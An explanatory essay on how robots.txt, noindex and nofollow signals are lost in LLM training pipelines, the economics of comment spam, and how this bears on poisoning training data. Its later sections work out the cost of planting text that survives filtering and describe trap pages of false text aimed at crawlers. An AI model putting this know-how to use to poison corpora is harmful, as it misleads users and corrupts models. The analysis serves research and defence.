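# How publisher signals and spam incentives shape the poisoning of training data

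## Publisher signals, link spam and the making of a training corpus

Publisher signals are machine-readable marks that site owners use to tell automated programs what they may fetch, use or trust. Owners use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, programs that fetch web pages and follow links to find more, to stay out of some or all of a site. They use a noindex tag to ask search engines to leave a page out of their results, and they mark a link nofollow to decline to vouch for the linked page. Site owners adopted all of these signals with search engines in mind. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, now gather the same pages to build a training corpus, the text on which a model is trained, but they no longer see the signals during most of that work. That may give people more reason to plant false or promotional text on the web, or it may make little difference.

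Google's *Preventing comment spam* (2005), the post that launched nofollow, gives the example of a blog comment that reads "Visit my discount pharmaceuticals site", with a link on the words "discount pharmaceuticals". The blog software automatically adds nofollow to the link. When Google crawls the page, it then gives the pharmacy no ranking credit for the link and doesn't penalize the blog for hosting it.

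A crawler collecting training text may fetch the same page and save a copy. A program later strips out the HTML, including the link and its nofollow mark, and keeps the visible words. Unless a filter catches it, the sentence "Visit my discount pharmaceuticals site" then goes to the model in the same plain text as the blogger's own post. This breaks no rule, because nofollow applies only to the link, which has been removed.

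### What the signals ask for

Robots.txt is the oldest of these signals. Martijn Koster defined it in 1994, and the format now has an internet standard. The file sits at the top level of a site and consists of groups, each of which names one or more crawlers and then gives them rules. A rule takes one line:

`Disallow: /guestbook/`

A site owner can put the rule `Disallow: /guestbook/` under the line `User-agent: CCBot` to ask the crawler CCBot to keep away from every page whose path begins with /guestbook/. If two rules conflict, the crawler should follow the one with the longer match, and if no group of rules applies to a crawler, it may visit any page. In *RFC 9309*, the standard for these rules, Koster, Illyes and colleagues write that crawlers are "requested to honor" the rules, which are "not a form of access authorization". An owner who needs to shut visitors out has to use a password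 or something like it. The robots.txt file is also public, so anyone can read in it the paths the owner would rather keep quiet.

The noindex tag goes in the head of a page, the part of the HTML that readers don't see:

`<meta name="robots" content="noindex">`

For files such as PDFs, the server can send the same request in its response header. According to Google's *Block Search indexing with noindex*, the company then drops the page from its search results entirely, even if other sites link to it, though other search engines may interpret the tag differently. A crawler has to fetch the page to see the request, so it will miss the request if the owner also blocks the page in robots.txt. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* limits the tag to search crawlers, and an owner who wants to block AdsBot, another Google crawler, may have to add a separate tag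 that names it. A developer collecting training text could fairly say that noindex doesn't apply to them.

Nofollow sits inside the link:

`<a href="..." rel="nofollow">discount pharmaceuticals</a>`

At first Google did not count links marked `nofollow`. Google (2019) turned the mark into a hint, which the company weighs along with other evidence, and added two more specific values: `ugc` for links in user-generated content such as comments, and `sponsored` for paid links. It expected to keep treating most nofollow links as before. Google points out that a crawler may still reach a page linked with `nofollow` through a sitemap or a link on another site.

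Nothing enforces these signals, and researchers have had to measure whether AI crawlers comply. Even if a crawler obeyed them all, none would let a site owner allow the use of an article but exclude the comments on the same page. Robots.txt comes closest because it can name an AI crawler, but it works on addresses and cannot single out part of a page, so the owner would have to store the comments at separate addresses. Google's *Tips for reducing comment spam* (2007) suggested a similar arrangement for guestbooks, so that bad links in them would not count against the site, but warned that it would not stop spammers from posting.

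### Why links were worth faking

The need for nofollow came from the way search engines rank pages. Brin and Page (1998), in *The anatomy of a large-scale hypertextual Web search engine*, the paper that presented Google, treated a link as a kind of vote. A vote counts for more when it comes from a page that itself has many votes, and each page splits its influence among all the links it contains. If pages T1 to Tn link to page A, the score of A is

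PR(A) = (1 − d) + d × ( PR(T1)/C(T1) + … + PR(Tn)/C(Tn) )

where C(T) is the number of links going out of page T and d is a constant, usually 0.85. So a page with a score of 5 and ten outgoing links adds 0.85 × 5/10, or 0.425, to the score of each page it links to. With a hundred outgoing links it would add a tenth of that. Google also credited the words of a link to the page it pointed to. A link on the words "discount pharmaceuticals" therefore helped the pharmacy twice, once in its general standing and once for people searching for those words.

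The formula takes no account of who wrote the link. A comment is third-party content, text on a page by someone other than the site's owner, yet a link inside it passed on the owner's standing. In *Web Spam Taxonomy*, Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina sort pages by how much access a spammer has to them. Some pages are out of reach, some belong to the spammer, who has to pay for domains and hosting, and some are "accessible", meaning that other people maintain them but the spammer can post something there, such as a blog comment. One target page gets the highest possible score when every page the spammer owns and every accessible page links directly to it. More links are always better, and comments let the spammer get them from sites with a standing that would be hard to build.

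Their sample comment reads, "Nice story. Read about my Las Vegas casino trip," with a link on the word "casino." A reader might not object to it. It doesn't need to persuade anyone, because it is link spam, which means links placed to raise a page's search ranking rather than to serve readers. With nofollow, the comment could stay, but its link would no longer pass on any ranking score.

### From crawl to corpus

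The builder of a training corpus isn't ranking pages and has little use for links. The steps in building a corpus follow a fairly standard order, and what happens to the pharmacy comment depends on the details of those steps.

A training corpus begins with a crawl of the web. Many builders don't run their own and start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives a sample of the web and gives away the copies, known as dumps. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a language model of that name, describes starting from 104 of these dumps, which supplied most of the text for the main phase of training. Robots.txt is usually read only during the crawl, because the file is separate from the page and a saved page doesn't include it. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the two lines that a site owner can add to robots.txt to stop its crawler, CCBot, from visiting. Adding them prevents only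 future visits. Pages in older dumps stay there unless someone removes them, and a builder who uses a hundred dumps is mostly using old ones.

Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, also honours nofollow by not following links that carry it. If a spam comment on a blog has a nofollow link to a pharmacy, CCBot won't follow the link, but it still saves the whole blog page, so the spammer's words enter the archive even though CCBot has fully complied with the signal. Common Crawl notes that nofollow was never meant to block access to content.

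The next step, text extraction, normally removes the noindex and nofollow marks inside a page. *OpenWebMath* (2023), a paper on a corpus of mathematical web pages, compares the two forms in which Common Crawl offers its pages: WARC files, which hold the raw HTML, and WET files, which hold plain text that Common Crawl has already extracted. Builders who start from WET files, as those of the older corpora C4 and CCNet did, never see either mark. More recent builders tend to start from WARC files, which preserve both marks, but then discard them during extraction. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes using a program called trafilatura to extract the main content of each page, without menus, footers or advertisements, and then deleting every web address left in the text.

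A builder who wanted to act on nofollow or `ugc` would have to do so during extraction, for example by dropping any paragraph that contains a link with either mark. That would remove the pharmacy comment, but it would miss comments without links, because the marks attach only to links. Someone who cares only about the words can therefore leave the link out. The extractor may also discard the whole comment thread as clutter, regardless of how the publisher marked the links.

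Filters then cut the collection down. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the steps behind FineWeb, a widely used open corpus. They include a blocklist of adult sites, a language classifier that keeps pages scoring at least 0.65 for English, and rules against low quality and repetition. About 40% of documents pass the language test, as *FineWeb2* (2025) reports. Other pipelines target spam more directly. *Olmo 3* describes removing documents with common spam phrases, and RefinedWeb's filters delete single lines that look like calls to action, such as "Visit my discount pharmaceuticals site." A comment that says "Nice story" and mentions a casino trip would be more likely to survive. These filters rely on a text's wording or the address it came from. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) traces FineWeb's layers of filtering to empirical evaluations and comparisons with earlier corpora, so rules are chosen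 because they produce better models, not because they follow publishers' wishes. A builder could still use noindex or nofollow as evidence in a filter, but only if it was saved during extraction.

Many pipelines remove duplicates next, though *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) places some of the quality filters after this step. Deduplication often misses a comment pasted onto a thousand blogs. The usual method, MinHash, compares short fingerprints of whole documents, and different blog posts remain different documents even when they share a comment. Methods that look for repeated paragraphs or passages are more likely to catch the comment, provided it is long enough to count as a match.

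The amount of spam in a corpus also depends on how its builders handle repeat crawls of the same page. FineWeb's builders removed duplicates within each Common Crawl snapshot separately, so a page that stays online for years can enter the corpus several times, along with its comments. *Olmo 3* describes comparing pages across snapshots and keeping the most recent version in each group of near-duplicates, which for a neglected blog may well be the version with the most spam. A builder who kept each page's address could in principle apply robots.txt again at this stage, by looking up the site's current rules before choosing which copy to keep.

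The Olmo 3 team began with 252.6 billion documents and kept 9.7 billion, or roughly one in 26, after filtering and deduplication. Those odds don't apply exactly to a planted text, because much of the removed material is duplicate or junk, and a careful author can write text that looks like neither.

In the last step, mixing, the builder combines the web text with other material, such as computer code or scientific papers, and decides how much of each the model will see. The builder can give a favoured source more weight or reduce a poor one to almost nothing. The noindex and nofollow signals were lost well before this stage, but a builder who still had the pages' addresses could lower the weight of forums or leave out sites whose publishers now ask AI crawlers to stay away.

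### Poisoning, training and retrieval

Data poisoning means placing content in training data to change how the trained model behaves, so whether something counts as poisoning depends on its purpose. A pharmacy spammer in 2005 posted comments to get a better place in search results, and any that later turned up in a training corpus did so by accident. Someone who posts the same kind of comment today so that a chatbot will recommend the pharmacy is poisoning the data. The two comments may be identical, in which case a filter based only on the text cannot tell them apart.

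Poisoning pressure is the amount of poisoning that people find worth attempting, given its cost and expected return. Pressure can be high even when very little poisoning succeeds, if attempts are cheap enough, and a corpus that would be easy to poison can face little pressure if nobody expects to profit from it. The expected return depends partly on the inclusion probability, the chance that text planted on the web ends up in a finished training corpus. Every step from crawl to mixing changes that chance, but the poisoner can't observe most of these steps and has to guess.

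Training is only one way web text reaches a chatbot's answers. It changes the model itself, usually months before anyone asks a question, and combines each document's influence with that of billions of others. Another is retrieval, in which a system fetches pages when someone asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. A single retrieved page can matter a lot, because the model may have only a handful to draw on.

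Publisher signals affect retrieval more than training, at least where a search engine does the fetching. Google treats AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers in its search service, as search results, so `noindex` applies to them. The `nosnippet` tag also stops Google from using a page's text as direct input to either. Retrieval relies on a ranking, so the old incentives to fake links carry over to it, as does two decades of work against link spam. A training corpus has no such ranking behind it, and mistakes in it last longer. If a blogger deletes the pharmacy comment, a system that fetches the page again no longer gets it, but a model already trained on the comment is unchanged.

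## What an ignored signal changes for spammers and site owners: the theory

Developers can disregard publisher signals in three ways. Their crawler can fetch a page that robots.txt disallows. It can also follow a nofollow link and discover pages it might not have found otherwise. Finally, their extraction program can discard the nofollow mark but keep the surrounding text.

These have different effects in the case of the blog with the pharmacy comment. If the blogger has disallowed the comment pages in robots.txt, a crawler that fetches them anyway adds a comment that the corpus would otherwise have missed. A crawler that follows the comment's nofollow link reaches the pharmacy's own site, whose pages may then enter the corpus too, though the crawler might have found them anyway through an ordinary link. Discarding the nofollow mark adds no text, and the builder only loses evidence that the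 blogger did not vouch for the link.

Even obeying nofollow perfectly would not keep a spam comment out of a corpus, because nofollow applies to the linked page, not to the words around the link. To exclude the comment, the corpus builder would have to go beyond what the blogger asked and treat nofollow as a sign of bad text. That would be a crude guess, since blog software also adds nofollow to links in helpful comments.

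### The spammer's break-even point

If a post costs c, succeeds with probability p and earns v when it succeeds, posting pays as long as

p × v > c

Suppose that a link earns something only on sites without nofollow, that a share f of sites uses nofollow, and that the spammer posts everywhere without checking. Then p is 1 − f, and spam stays profitable until f reaches

1 − c/v

The share of sites that must use nofollow before spam stops being profitable can be very high. If a post costs $0.0001 and a link that counts is worth $0.01 (both figures are invented for illustration), spam breaks even when 99% of sites use nofollow. At 90%, the average post would still return $0.001, ten times its cost. Profit per post would be down by 91%, which might drive out a spammer with other costs to cover, but one who already has the software would have no reason to stop.

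Wider use of nofollow could bring more spam for a while. A spammer who wants 100 links that count needs 100 posts if no site uses nofollow and about 1,000 if 90% do. A single blogger who adopts it barely changes that percentage and so should expect as many spam comments as before. Spammers who check for nofollow first would instead move on to unmarked blogs, but checking means fetching the page, which may take nearly as much work as posting.

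The same inequality applies to training, except that the words do the work and nofollow doesn't remove them. Let q be the inclusion probability and w the average worth of a comment that gets in. A comment that might earn money both ways pays when

(1 − f) × v + q × w > c

If every site used nofollow, only the training term would be left. The Olmo 3 team kept about one document in 26. If a planted comment had the same odds of being kept, a spammer paying $0.0001 per post would break even if each kept comment were worth just over a quarter of a cent. That is a small amount, but a single comment among billions of documents may well be worth nothing.

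Ignoring robots.txt changes this sum only modestly. If 30% of the pages a spammer posts on are off limits to AI crawlers, the spammer's expected return from training is about 1.4 times as high with a builder who ignores the rules as with one who obeys them. If only 5% are off limits, it is 1.05 times as high. Neither difference changes whether a scheme is profitable if it returns ten times its cost, or a tenth of it. And because robots.txt is public, a spammer who expected builders to obey it could post on pages that remain open.

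Using nofollow as a filter would do more, at least against people who write for search engines. They need to include a link to earn credit on sites without nofollow, and on sites with nofollow that link would flag the comment for removal. The filter would not affect people who write only for chatbots, since they can leave out the link.

### What the site owner gets back

Training changes more for the site owner. *Crawlers, adversaries, and exclusions* (Hardie, 2024), a paper for an Internet Architecture Board workshop, describes the old relationship between sites and search engines as basically cooperative. Some owners cheated, for example by describing their pages with misleading keywords, but sites wanted the traffic that search engines supplied. Robots.txt was voluntary, and it worked partly because of this cooperation. It also helped that owners could block a crawler's addresses, or recognize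 a disobedient crawler and send it garbage.

A model trained on a page writes its own answers and doesn't bring attention to the source. Hardie argues that, as a result, site owners now have to guard their content against crawlers, whereas search engines had to guard against owners who wanted more attention than their pages deserved. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) similarly write that publishers welcomed search engines because the two exchanged value, and they see no such exchange between publishers and AI providers. Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*, a post for the internet company Cloudflare, describes AI as "taking everything and sending back nothing". Cloudflare sells tools for blocking and charging crawlers, and its own measurements show that "nothing" is an exaggeration.

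Cloudflare counts how many pages a crawler operator requests from websites for each visitor it sends them. Its *The crawl-to-click gap* puts Anthropic at 286,000 pages per visitor in January 2025 and 38,000 that July. TechnologyChecker's *Search Engine Market Share Q3 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's data, gives third-quarter figures of 988 for Anthropic, 309 for OpenAI and 4.9 for Google. The gap is still wide, but it has narrowed very quickly.

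The ratio is an imperfect measure of what training gives back. Chowdhury (2026) points out in *terms.txt*, a proposal for a richer version of robots.txt, that visits from apps often arrive with no record of their origin, so the true imbalance may be smaller. The ratio also combines fetches for different purposes. Training accounted for 52% of crawler requests in June 2026, according to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026). A fetch that helps answer a live question can produce a visitor, but a fetch for training, by design, doesn't. An operator can therefore improve its ratio by sending more visitors from its search product while its training crawler still sends none.

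Owners may still gain something from letting AI crawlers in. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) compares large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers with publishers that had not yet done so or never did. Weekly visits to the blockers fell by about 7% within six weeks. A panel of human browsing showed a similar but less certain drop, so the decline was probably not just lost bot traffic. Zhao and Berman favor the explanation that chatbots mentioned the blockers less often. If so, training is unlikely to be the cause, because six weeks is very little time for a missing article to affect a newly released model. Retrieval would fit the timing better, but so would some other change the publishers made at the same time. The analysis also stops at May 2024, before AI answers became common in Google's results.

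An owner who gets nothing from training may still have to accept some crawlers. Chowdhury notes that Google's crawler serves both search and AI products, so blocking it means giving up most search visitors. Google offers a separate opt-out from training, Google-Extended, but Hardie observes that Google decides which uses it covers. Owners are therefore freer to resist crawlers that bring them no search traffic.

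### Pages that only a disobedient crawler reads

An owner who wants to mislead AI crawlers can put false text on a forbidden page, which is safer than an ordinary page because fewer readers and search engines will see it. The owner disallows a path such as /trap/ for all crawlers in robots.txt, puts the text there and links to it from a spot where readers are unlikely to click. Search crawlers that obey robots.txt never fetch the page, so its text does the site little harm in search.

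A crawler that fetches the forbidden path shows that it ignores robots.txt, whatever name it uses. Chowdhury stresses that a site cannot use robots.txt to check whether a visitor calling itself GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, really is GPTBot. The forbidden path gets around this weakness because the owner only has to see which visitors request it. The owner can then block their addresses or, as some do, send them more false text.

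This kind of poisoning depends far more on crawlers ignoring a signal than comment spam does. If every crawler obeyed the signal, the false text would never reach a corpus, and owners would have little reason to write it. A builder can also avoid all of the false text by following robots.txt, without needing a filter to detect it.

The arrangement works only if the rule also covers search crawlers. If an owner bars GPTBot from a page but allows Google's crawler, Google will receive the false text. The owner could show different text to different crawlers, but would have to rely on their user-agent names being accurate. Some of the visitors caught on a page closed to all crawlers will also have nothing to do with training. They may be archivists' crawlers, agents acting for a user, or curious people who found the page listed in robots.txt.

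Proving that the text reached a model is harder. Hardie mentions "trap streets", the invented roads that mapmakers draw to catch copyists. An owner could similarly invent a fact, publish it only on the forbidden page and later ask a chatbot about it. If the answer includes the fact, the developer may still have properly collected a copy of the page from another site. If it doesn't, the developer may have collected the forbidden page anyway, since a filter may have removed it before training or the model may not have learned a fact that appeared only once in its training data.

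A site owner also has little obvious to gain from publishing false pages. One false page will barely change a corpus of billions of pages, and any deterrent effect depends on many other owners doing the same. The practice makes most sense for owners who are angry enough to do it without gaining anything, or who mainly want to waste the crawler's time.

### When obedience raises the share of spam

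When a dataset builder obeys robots.txt, the share of spam in the data rises if careful owners block AI crawlers at a higher rate than spammers do. Suppose the web has 80 careful pages and 20 spam pages, and owners block crawlers from 30% of the careful pages and 5% of the spam pages. The builder is left with 56 careful pages and 19 spam pages, so the share of spam rises from 20% to about 25%.

Obeying the signal cuts the number of spam pages from 20 to 19. This helps very slightly if a model's behaviour depends on the number of planted documents it reads rather than their share. But a builder who needs 100 pages and replaces the missing 25 from the same open sites would end up with about 25 spam pages, which is worse in both number and share.

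The example depends on careful site owners blocking crawlers more than others do, and there is some evidence that they do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) found that 60.0% of reputable news sites disallow at least one AI crawler in robots.txt, compared with 9.1% of misinformation sites. However, misinformation sites are not the same as spam sites, and the study did not examine any training corpus.

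Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, gives a formal reason to expect this pattern. Publishers in his model differ in quality, θ, which runs from 0 to 1. An AI search engine keeps a fraction e of each page's value by answering questions itself. A publisher that stays open earns r(1 − e)θ from the remaining visits. One that closes earns ωθ − κ, where ω is what subscriptions, licences and direct readers bring in per unit of quality and κ is the fixed cost of closing. Once closing pays for anyone, the publishers that stay open are those with

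θ ≤ κ / (ω − r(1 − e))

The best publishers leave first because they earn more from subscriptions, while blocking costs every publisher the same. With the values in Peyronnet's worked example (r = 1, ω = 0.6 and κ = 0.3), nobody leaves until the engine keeps 70% of a page's value. At 72%, publishers with quality above about 0.94 leave, which is the top 6% if quality is spread evenly. Lowering the cost of blocking, κ, to 0.2 reduces that cutoff to about 0.63, and more than a third of publishers leave.

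Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI*, reach a similar ordering in a different way. Creators on a platform decide whether to share their work with its AI, which then competes with them for readers. The platform pays a fraction of its AI revenue to those who share. If nobody else is sharing, a creator gains from sharing only when that fraction exceeds the creator's portion of all the content, measured by a score that combines quality and quantity. At a payout of 20%, someone with 5% of the content shares and someone with 40% withholds, because the larger creator would lose more by strengthening a rival than it would gain from the payout. With no payout, everyone withholds. Most websites receive no payment, yet only about a tenth of the top million restrict AI crawlers, according to a figure Peyronnet cites, so real owners must either be less calculating than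 the model assumes or hope for something else in return.

Neither model includes spammers. Adding them to Peyronnet's would probably make the open web look worse. A pharmacy that posts spam comments funds them from sales and doesn't need visits to the pages they appear on, so its spam would stay open however much of a page's value the engine kept. Peyronnet also proves that beyond a certain level of extraction the open corpus dies out, because shrinking revenue no longer pays for enough new writing. Spam could continue past that level because sales would still fund it.

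The more important assumption here is that blocking works. In Peyronnet's model, a publisher that blocks the crawler is out of the corpus, and in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (2026), the AI loses whatever a creator withholds. If the crawler ignores robots.txt, the 24 careful pages come back along with one page of spam, and the share of spam falls back to 20%. The builder gets a cleaner corpus by ignoring the owners' wishes, at least until the owners switch to technical blocks or start planting false text.

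Filtering can easily matter more than whether a builder obeys the signal. Suppose a filter removes 80% of spam and 10% of careful pages. A builder who obeys the signal would then have about 7% spam, and one who ignores it about 5%. That two-point difference is much smaller than the filter's reduction in spam for either builder.

Careful owners will not always block more than others. Cloudflare, which Chowdhury says serves more than a fifth of the web, announced that from September 15, 2026 it would block training crawlers by default on pages with advertising on newly added sites. The default covers ad-funded content farms as well as newspapers, though someone who wants a crawler to read planted text can opt out.

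### How training differs from ranking as a target

Researchers have used game theory to study how publishers compete for search rankings. *A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) models a game in which each publisher chooses what to write about, the search engine ranks the documents, and only the top publisher for a query earns anything. Publishers see the result and can revise their documents, even without knowing the ranking rule. *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) uses such a game to explain why publishers copy documents that have ranked highly before, as students also did in ranking contests. *Competitive Search* (Kurland and Tennenholtz, 2022) attributes this copying to the fact that past rankings are the only information publishers have about the undisclosed ranking rule.

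This work mostly concerns legitimate editing. Kurland and Tennenholtz leave spam aside, as does the more recent *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026). Still, the work describes a link spammer's situation quite well, because the spammer can search for "discount pharmaceuticals", see where the pharmacy ranks, change something and search again.

Someone trying to poison a training corpus gets much less feedback. No developer publishes a list of which documents shaped an answer. If a chatbot recommends the pharmacy, the reason may be the planted comments, somebody else's article or a page the system just retrieved. Open corpora such as FineWeb are a partial exception. Anyone can search them to see whether a sentence survived the filters, but not whether a model learned from it. Poor feedback makes it hard to improve a method, but it is less of a problem for someone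 selling the service, since clients can't easily tell that the poisoning failed.

Poisoning training data also takes longer to benefit a spammer than manipulating search results does. A pharmacy with a 20% chance of losing its web address each month would have only a 7% chance of still using that address a year later, so a recommendation that arrives then is worth very little to it now. An established brand or a government can wait. A shift from search to training should therefore favour patient poisoners over spammers who change addresses every few weeks.

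Once planted text has influenced a model, that influence is hard to remove. A search engine can stop counting a bad link and recalculate its rankings, but a developer has to retrain the model, adjust the existing one or block certain answers. Because developers keep reusing old Common Crawl dumps, one successful post might also influence several models. A company that plants a false claim and later regrets it can't take it back either.

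The amount of text needed is different again. Each extra link adds a little to a page's ranking, while a retrieval system reads only a few documents. Dekel, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems*, represent an AI answer as a weighted average:

answer = α × (average of the k closest documents) + (1 − α) × z

Here z can stand for what the language model already knows, and α is the weight given to retrieved pages. If α is 0.8 and the system reads four pages, each page supplies a fifth of the answer. Publishers can see who gets cited and keep editing their pages, and Dekel and colleagues show that when the closest document gets all the credit, this contest may never reach a stable outcome. They treat z as fixed, so their model doesn't cover poisoning the training data, which is an attempt to change z.

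Experiments have to establish how many planted documents it takes to change a model's answer, but posting costs alone are unlikely to prevent it. Suppose an answer changes only after 1,000 planted comments reach the corpus, and one in 26 gets through. The poisoner needs 26,000 posts, which cost $2.60 at the illustrative price of $0.0001 each. But this calculation rests on a weak assumption, that each comment gets through or fails independently of the others. A rule that deletes one copy of a sentence will usually delete all of them, so 26,000 identical comments might leave either thousands in the corpus or none.

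## What happened to comment and wiki spam after nofollow

The launch of nofollow on January 18, 2005 is the closest thing to a real test of the spammer's break-even arithmetic. MSN Search and Yahoo supported Google's scheme, and makers of popular blog software agreed to apply the mark automatically. The sudden change created a natural experiment in which people can compare what happened before and after. But it had no control group, because Google's first list of supporters already included LiveJournal, Blogger, WordPress and MSN Spaces, and most bloggers would get the mark through a software update.

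Some blogs didn't use nofollow, but comparing them with those that did would have revealed little about whether nofollow deterred spammers. Suppose a spammer sent the same comment to every blog. If nofollow had persuaded that spammer to give up, spam would have decreased on both groups of blogs, and the comparison would have shown no difference.

People also judged nofollow by two different results, the amount of spam that blogs received and the harm it did to search rankings. Google's announcement left room for both. Matt Cutts and Jason Shellen titled it "Preventing comment spam" and described "a new tag that blocks it", but then gave a narrower aim, to "make sure that spammers get no benefit from abusing public areas". Nofollow could fully achieve that narrower aim even if spammers kept posting as much as ever. Two years later, WordPress developers were still arguing about which was the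 real aim. When one of them wrote that nofollow had never been meant to stop comment spam, Jaquith (2007), in *Eliminate rel="nofollow"*, replied by quoting the title of Google's post.

### What people expected in January 2005

The programmer Simon Willison guessed a day early that nofollow was coming, partly from the source code of other people's pages. In *rel="nofollow"*, Willison (2005) welcomed "an official way of fighting the economics of comment spam" and thought it could help if the major blog and wiki makers adopted it. He also passed on the blogger Mark Pilgrim's gloomier prediction that spammers would post anyway on the off chance of finding an undefended site.

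Mason (2006) quotes Pilgrim's argument at more length in *Blog Spam, and a 'nofollow' Post-Mortem*. "Spammers don't read blogs," Pilgrim wrote, "they just write to them." He argued that spammers write one program for millions of sites and don't check the results on each, so they would never notice that spamming a particular blog no longer benefited them. Pilgrim seems to have written this before nofollow existed, since he was discussing blogs that show web addresses as plain text instead of links.

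In *More Spam To Follow*, the web designer Eric Meyer (2005) predicted that spam would grow because Google, by giving bloggers a way to deny credit to links, had confirmed that comment spam worked. One reader objected that spammers could easily find that out for themselves. A contributor to a WordPress mailing list had a partial answer in *Support for "nofollow"*. The contributor wrote that the message until then had been that search engines discounted links in comments and guestbooks, and that many spammers had not bothered with comment bots because they had better ways to get links. Now they knew that unmarked comment links were worth having, and the contributor expected them to concentrate on neglected blogs, which they could recognize by their old software.

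Ryan Boren, a WordPress developer, made the best case for nofollow in *"Nofollow" Rant* (2005). Boren compared ordinary spam filters to The Club, a steering-wheel lock that makes one car less attractive to thieves, and nofollow to LoJack, a hidden tracker that makes stealing cars less attractive in general. Boren added that blogs would have to apply nofollow uniformly. That is a demanding condition if posting costs so little that spam is still profitable when nine in ten blogs use nofollow.

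All of these forecasts were about the amount of spam. Meyer was the most pessimistic about that but still thought nofollow would improve Google's search results.

### Whether people posted less spam

By 2006, some bloggers had given up on nofollow. In *Google's embarrassing mistake* (2006), the journalist Dylan Tweney called it a "complete failure". Comment spam was "thicker than ever", he wrote, because an extra comment costs almost nothing to post and people can still click on a nofollow link. Mason agreed. Matt Mullenweg, the founder of WordPress and one of nofollow's original supporters, wrote in *wikipedia nofollows* (January 2007) that spam in comments and trackbacks (automatic notices that another blog has linked to a post) was "100 times worse" than two years earlier. He doubted that nofollow had had much effect, though he was still glad to have tried it.

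Mullenweg was in a good position to know, since his company ran the comment filter Akismet, but he gave no figures. Even a hundredfold rise in spam would not show that nofollow had no effect. If nofollow had halved spam, the rise without it would have been two hundredfold, and bloggers could not have known this. Blogging was growing fast in those years, and spammers' tools were improving. Evron (2006), in *Comment Spam*, warned that new bots had made existing blog defences almost useless.

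Bloggers' impressions also depend on which spam they see. Mason agreed that the total had not fallen, but he hardly saw any on his own blog. He asked each commenter to type his first name and preview the comment before posting it, and only about one spam comment a week got through. A training corpus is exposed only to spam that gets through and stays up, because a crawler never collects the comments that a filter stopped, but the post-mortems of 2006 and 2007 mostly concern the number of attempts.

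No published count of comment spam appears to cover the periods both before and after nofollow launched in January 2005. The closest thing to a time series is in *Pings, Spings, Splogs and the Splogosphere* (Kolari, 2007), which studied pings, the short messages that blogs send to announce new posts. Over four days in January 2007, 64% of pings from English-language blogs were spam, compared with nearly 75% a year earlier. Both figures come from after the launch, and they measure fake blogs, not comments on real ones. Nofollow might have encouraged fake blogs, because spammers can leave links unmarked on pages they own.

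In *Proliferation and detection of blog spam*, Abu-Nimeh and Chen (2010) ran a classifier over a single sample of 1,048,567 blog comments from the second half of June 2009 and found that more than 75% were spam. Most blog software added nofollow by default by then, so this is good evidence that widespread use of nofollow did not eliminate comment spam. The figure doesn't show whether there would have been more spam without it. Abu-Nimeh and Chen also traced over half of the spam to six blocks of internet addresses, so the total could have risen or fallen sharply because one operation started up or shut down, regardless of whether bloggers used nofollow.

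Spam that could not have earned any search credit gives Pilgrim's explanation some support. One person who replied to Mullenweg ran a site where nothing appeared until an administrator approved it, and bots kept filling in the form anyway. Search Engine Land's *Nofollow couldn't save the Google webmaster blog from comment spam*, by Barry Schwartz, describes comment sections full of spam even where Google's crawler could not see the comments.

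However, *Why comment spam still exists* (Belam, 2011) described a subtler kind of spammer who particularly sought out blogs without nofollow. Nofollow may only have sent these spammers to other sites. WordPress developers had worried about this in 2007, when they discussed removing nofollow from their software. One feared that WordPress blogs would become a "tastier" target, and Jaquith concluded that blog makers might be stuck with nofollow because the first to drop it would suffer. Giving up nofollow can therefore be risky for any one site, even if nofollow does little to reduce spam overall.

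Schwartz was writing about Google's decision, on January 11, 2019, to close the comments on its blog for site owners, where it had published much of its advice about spam. Google's Gary Illyes announced the closure in *An update on the Google Webmaster Central blog comments* (2019). He explained that most comments over the years had been off-topic "or even outright spammy", and admitted that this was ironic. Schwartz concluded that nofollow had failed to prevent comment spam, and Illyes objected, as Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Nofollow Link Attribute Didn't Help Improve Blog Comments; Sorry* (2019) recounts. Schwartz's conclusion is fair as a remark about the title of the 2005 announcement. But one blog's comments, with no numbers, are weak evidence about the total amount of spam and no evidence about rankings.

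### Wikipedia and the value of a click

Wikipedia's contributors debated nofollow as soon as it appeared. They already had a blacklist of spammers' sites, and volunteers usually removed bad links quickly, according to *Nofollow tag* (2005), an article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost. Tim Starling, a developer, noted that other websites republish Wikipedia's articles and that some copies would probably leave out the nofollow tag. Spammers might then still gain from those copies, and training pipelines now drop the tag too.

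In January 2007, Wikipedia applied nofollow to all external links in its articles. In *Autonomous Link Spam Detection in Purely Collaborative Environments* (2011), West, Agrawal and colleagues pointed out that spammers could no longer use links there to raise their search rankings and had to get people to click. The researchers recorded 238,371 links that people added to English Wikipedia during parts of February and March 2011. Of the 188,210 that led to ordinary web pages, trusted editors removed 2,865, or 1.5%, with a quick undo button for plainly unproductive edits. From these removals, the researchers kept only edits that had added a single link and little else, which left 1,095 clear cases of spam.

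The 1.5% is not a spam rate, since editors also remove links in other ways and miss some spam. West and colleagues described spam on Wikipedia as annoying but not pervasive, and most of it was not commercial. Either nofollow or the editors alone may have driven commercial spammers away, and there is no way to tell which without a similar sample from before 2007. *Link Spamming Wikipedia for Profit* (2011), by West's group, found that the typical spammer relied on links staying up for a long time, and that few people saw those links because editors removed them.

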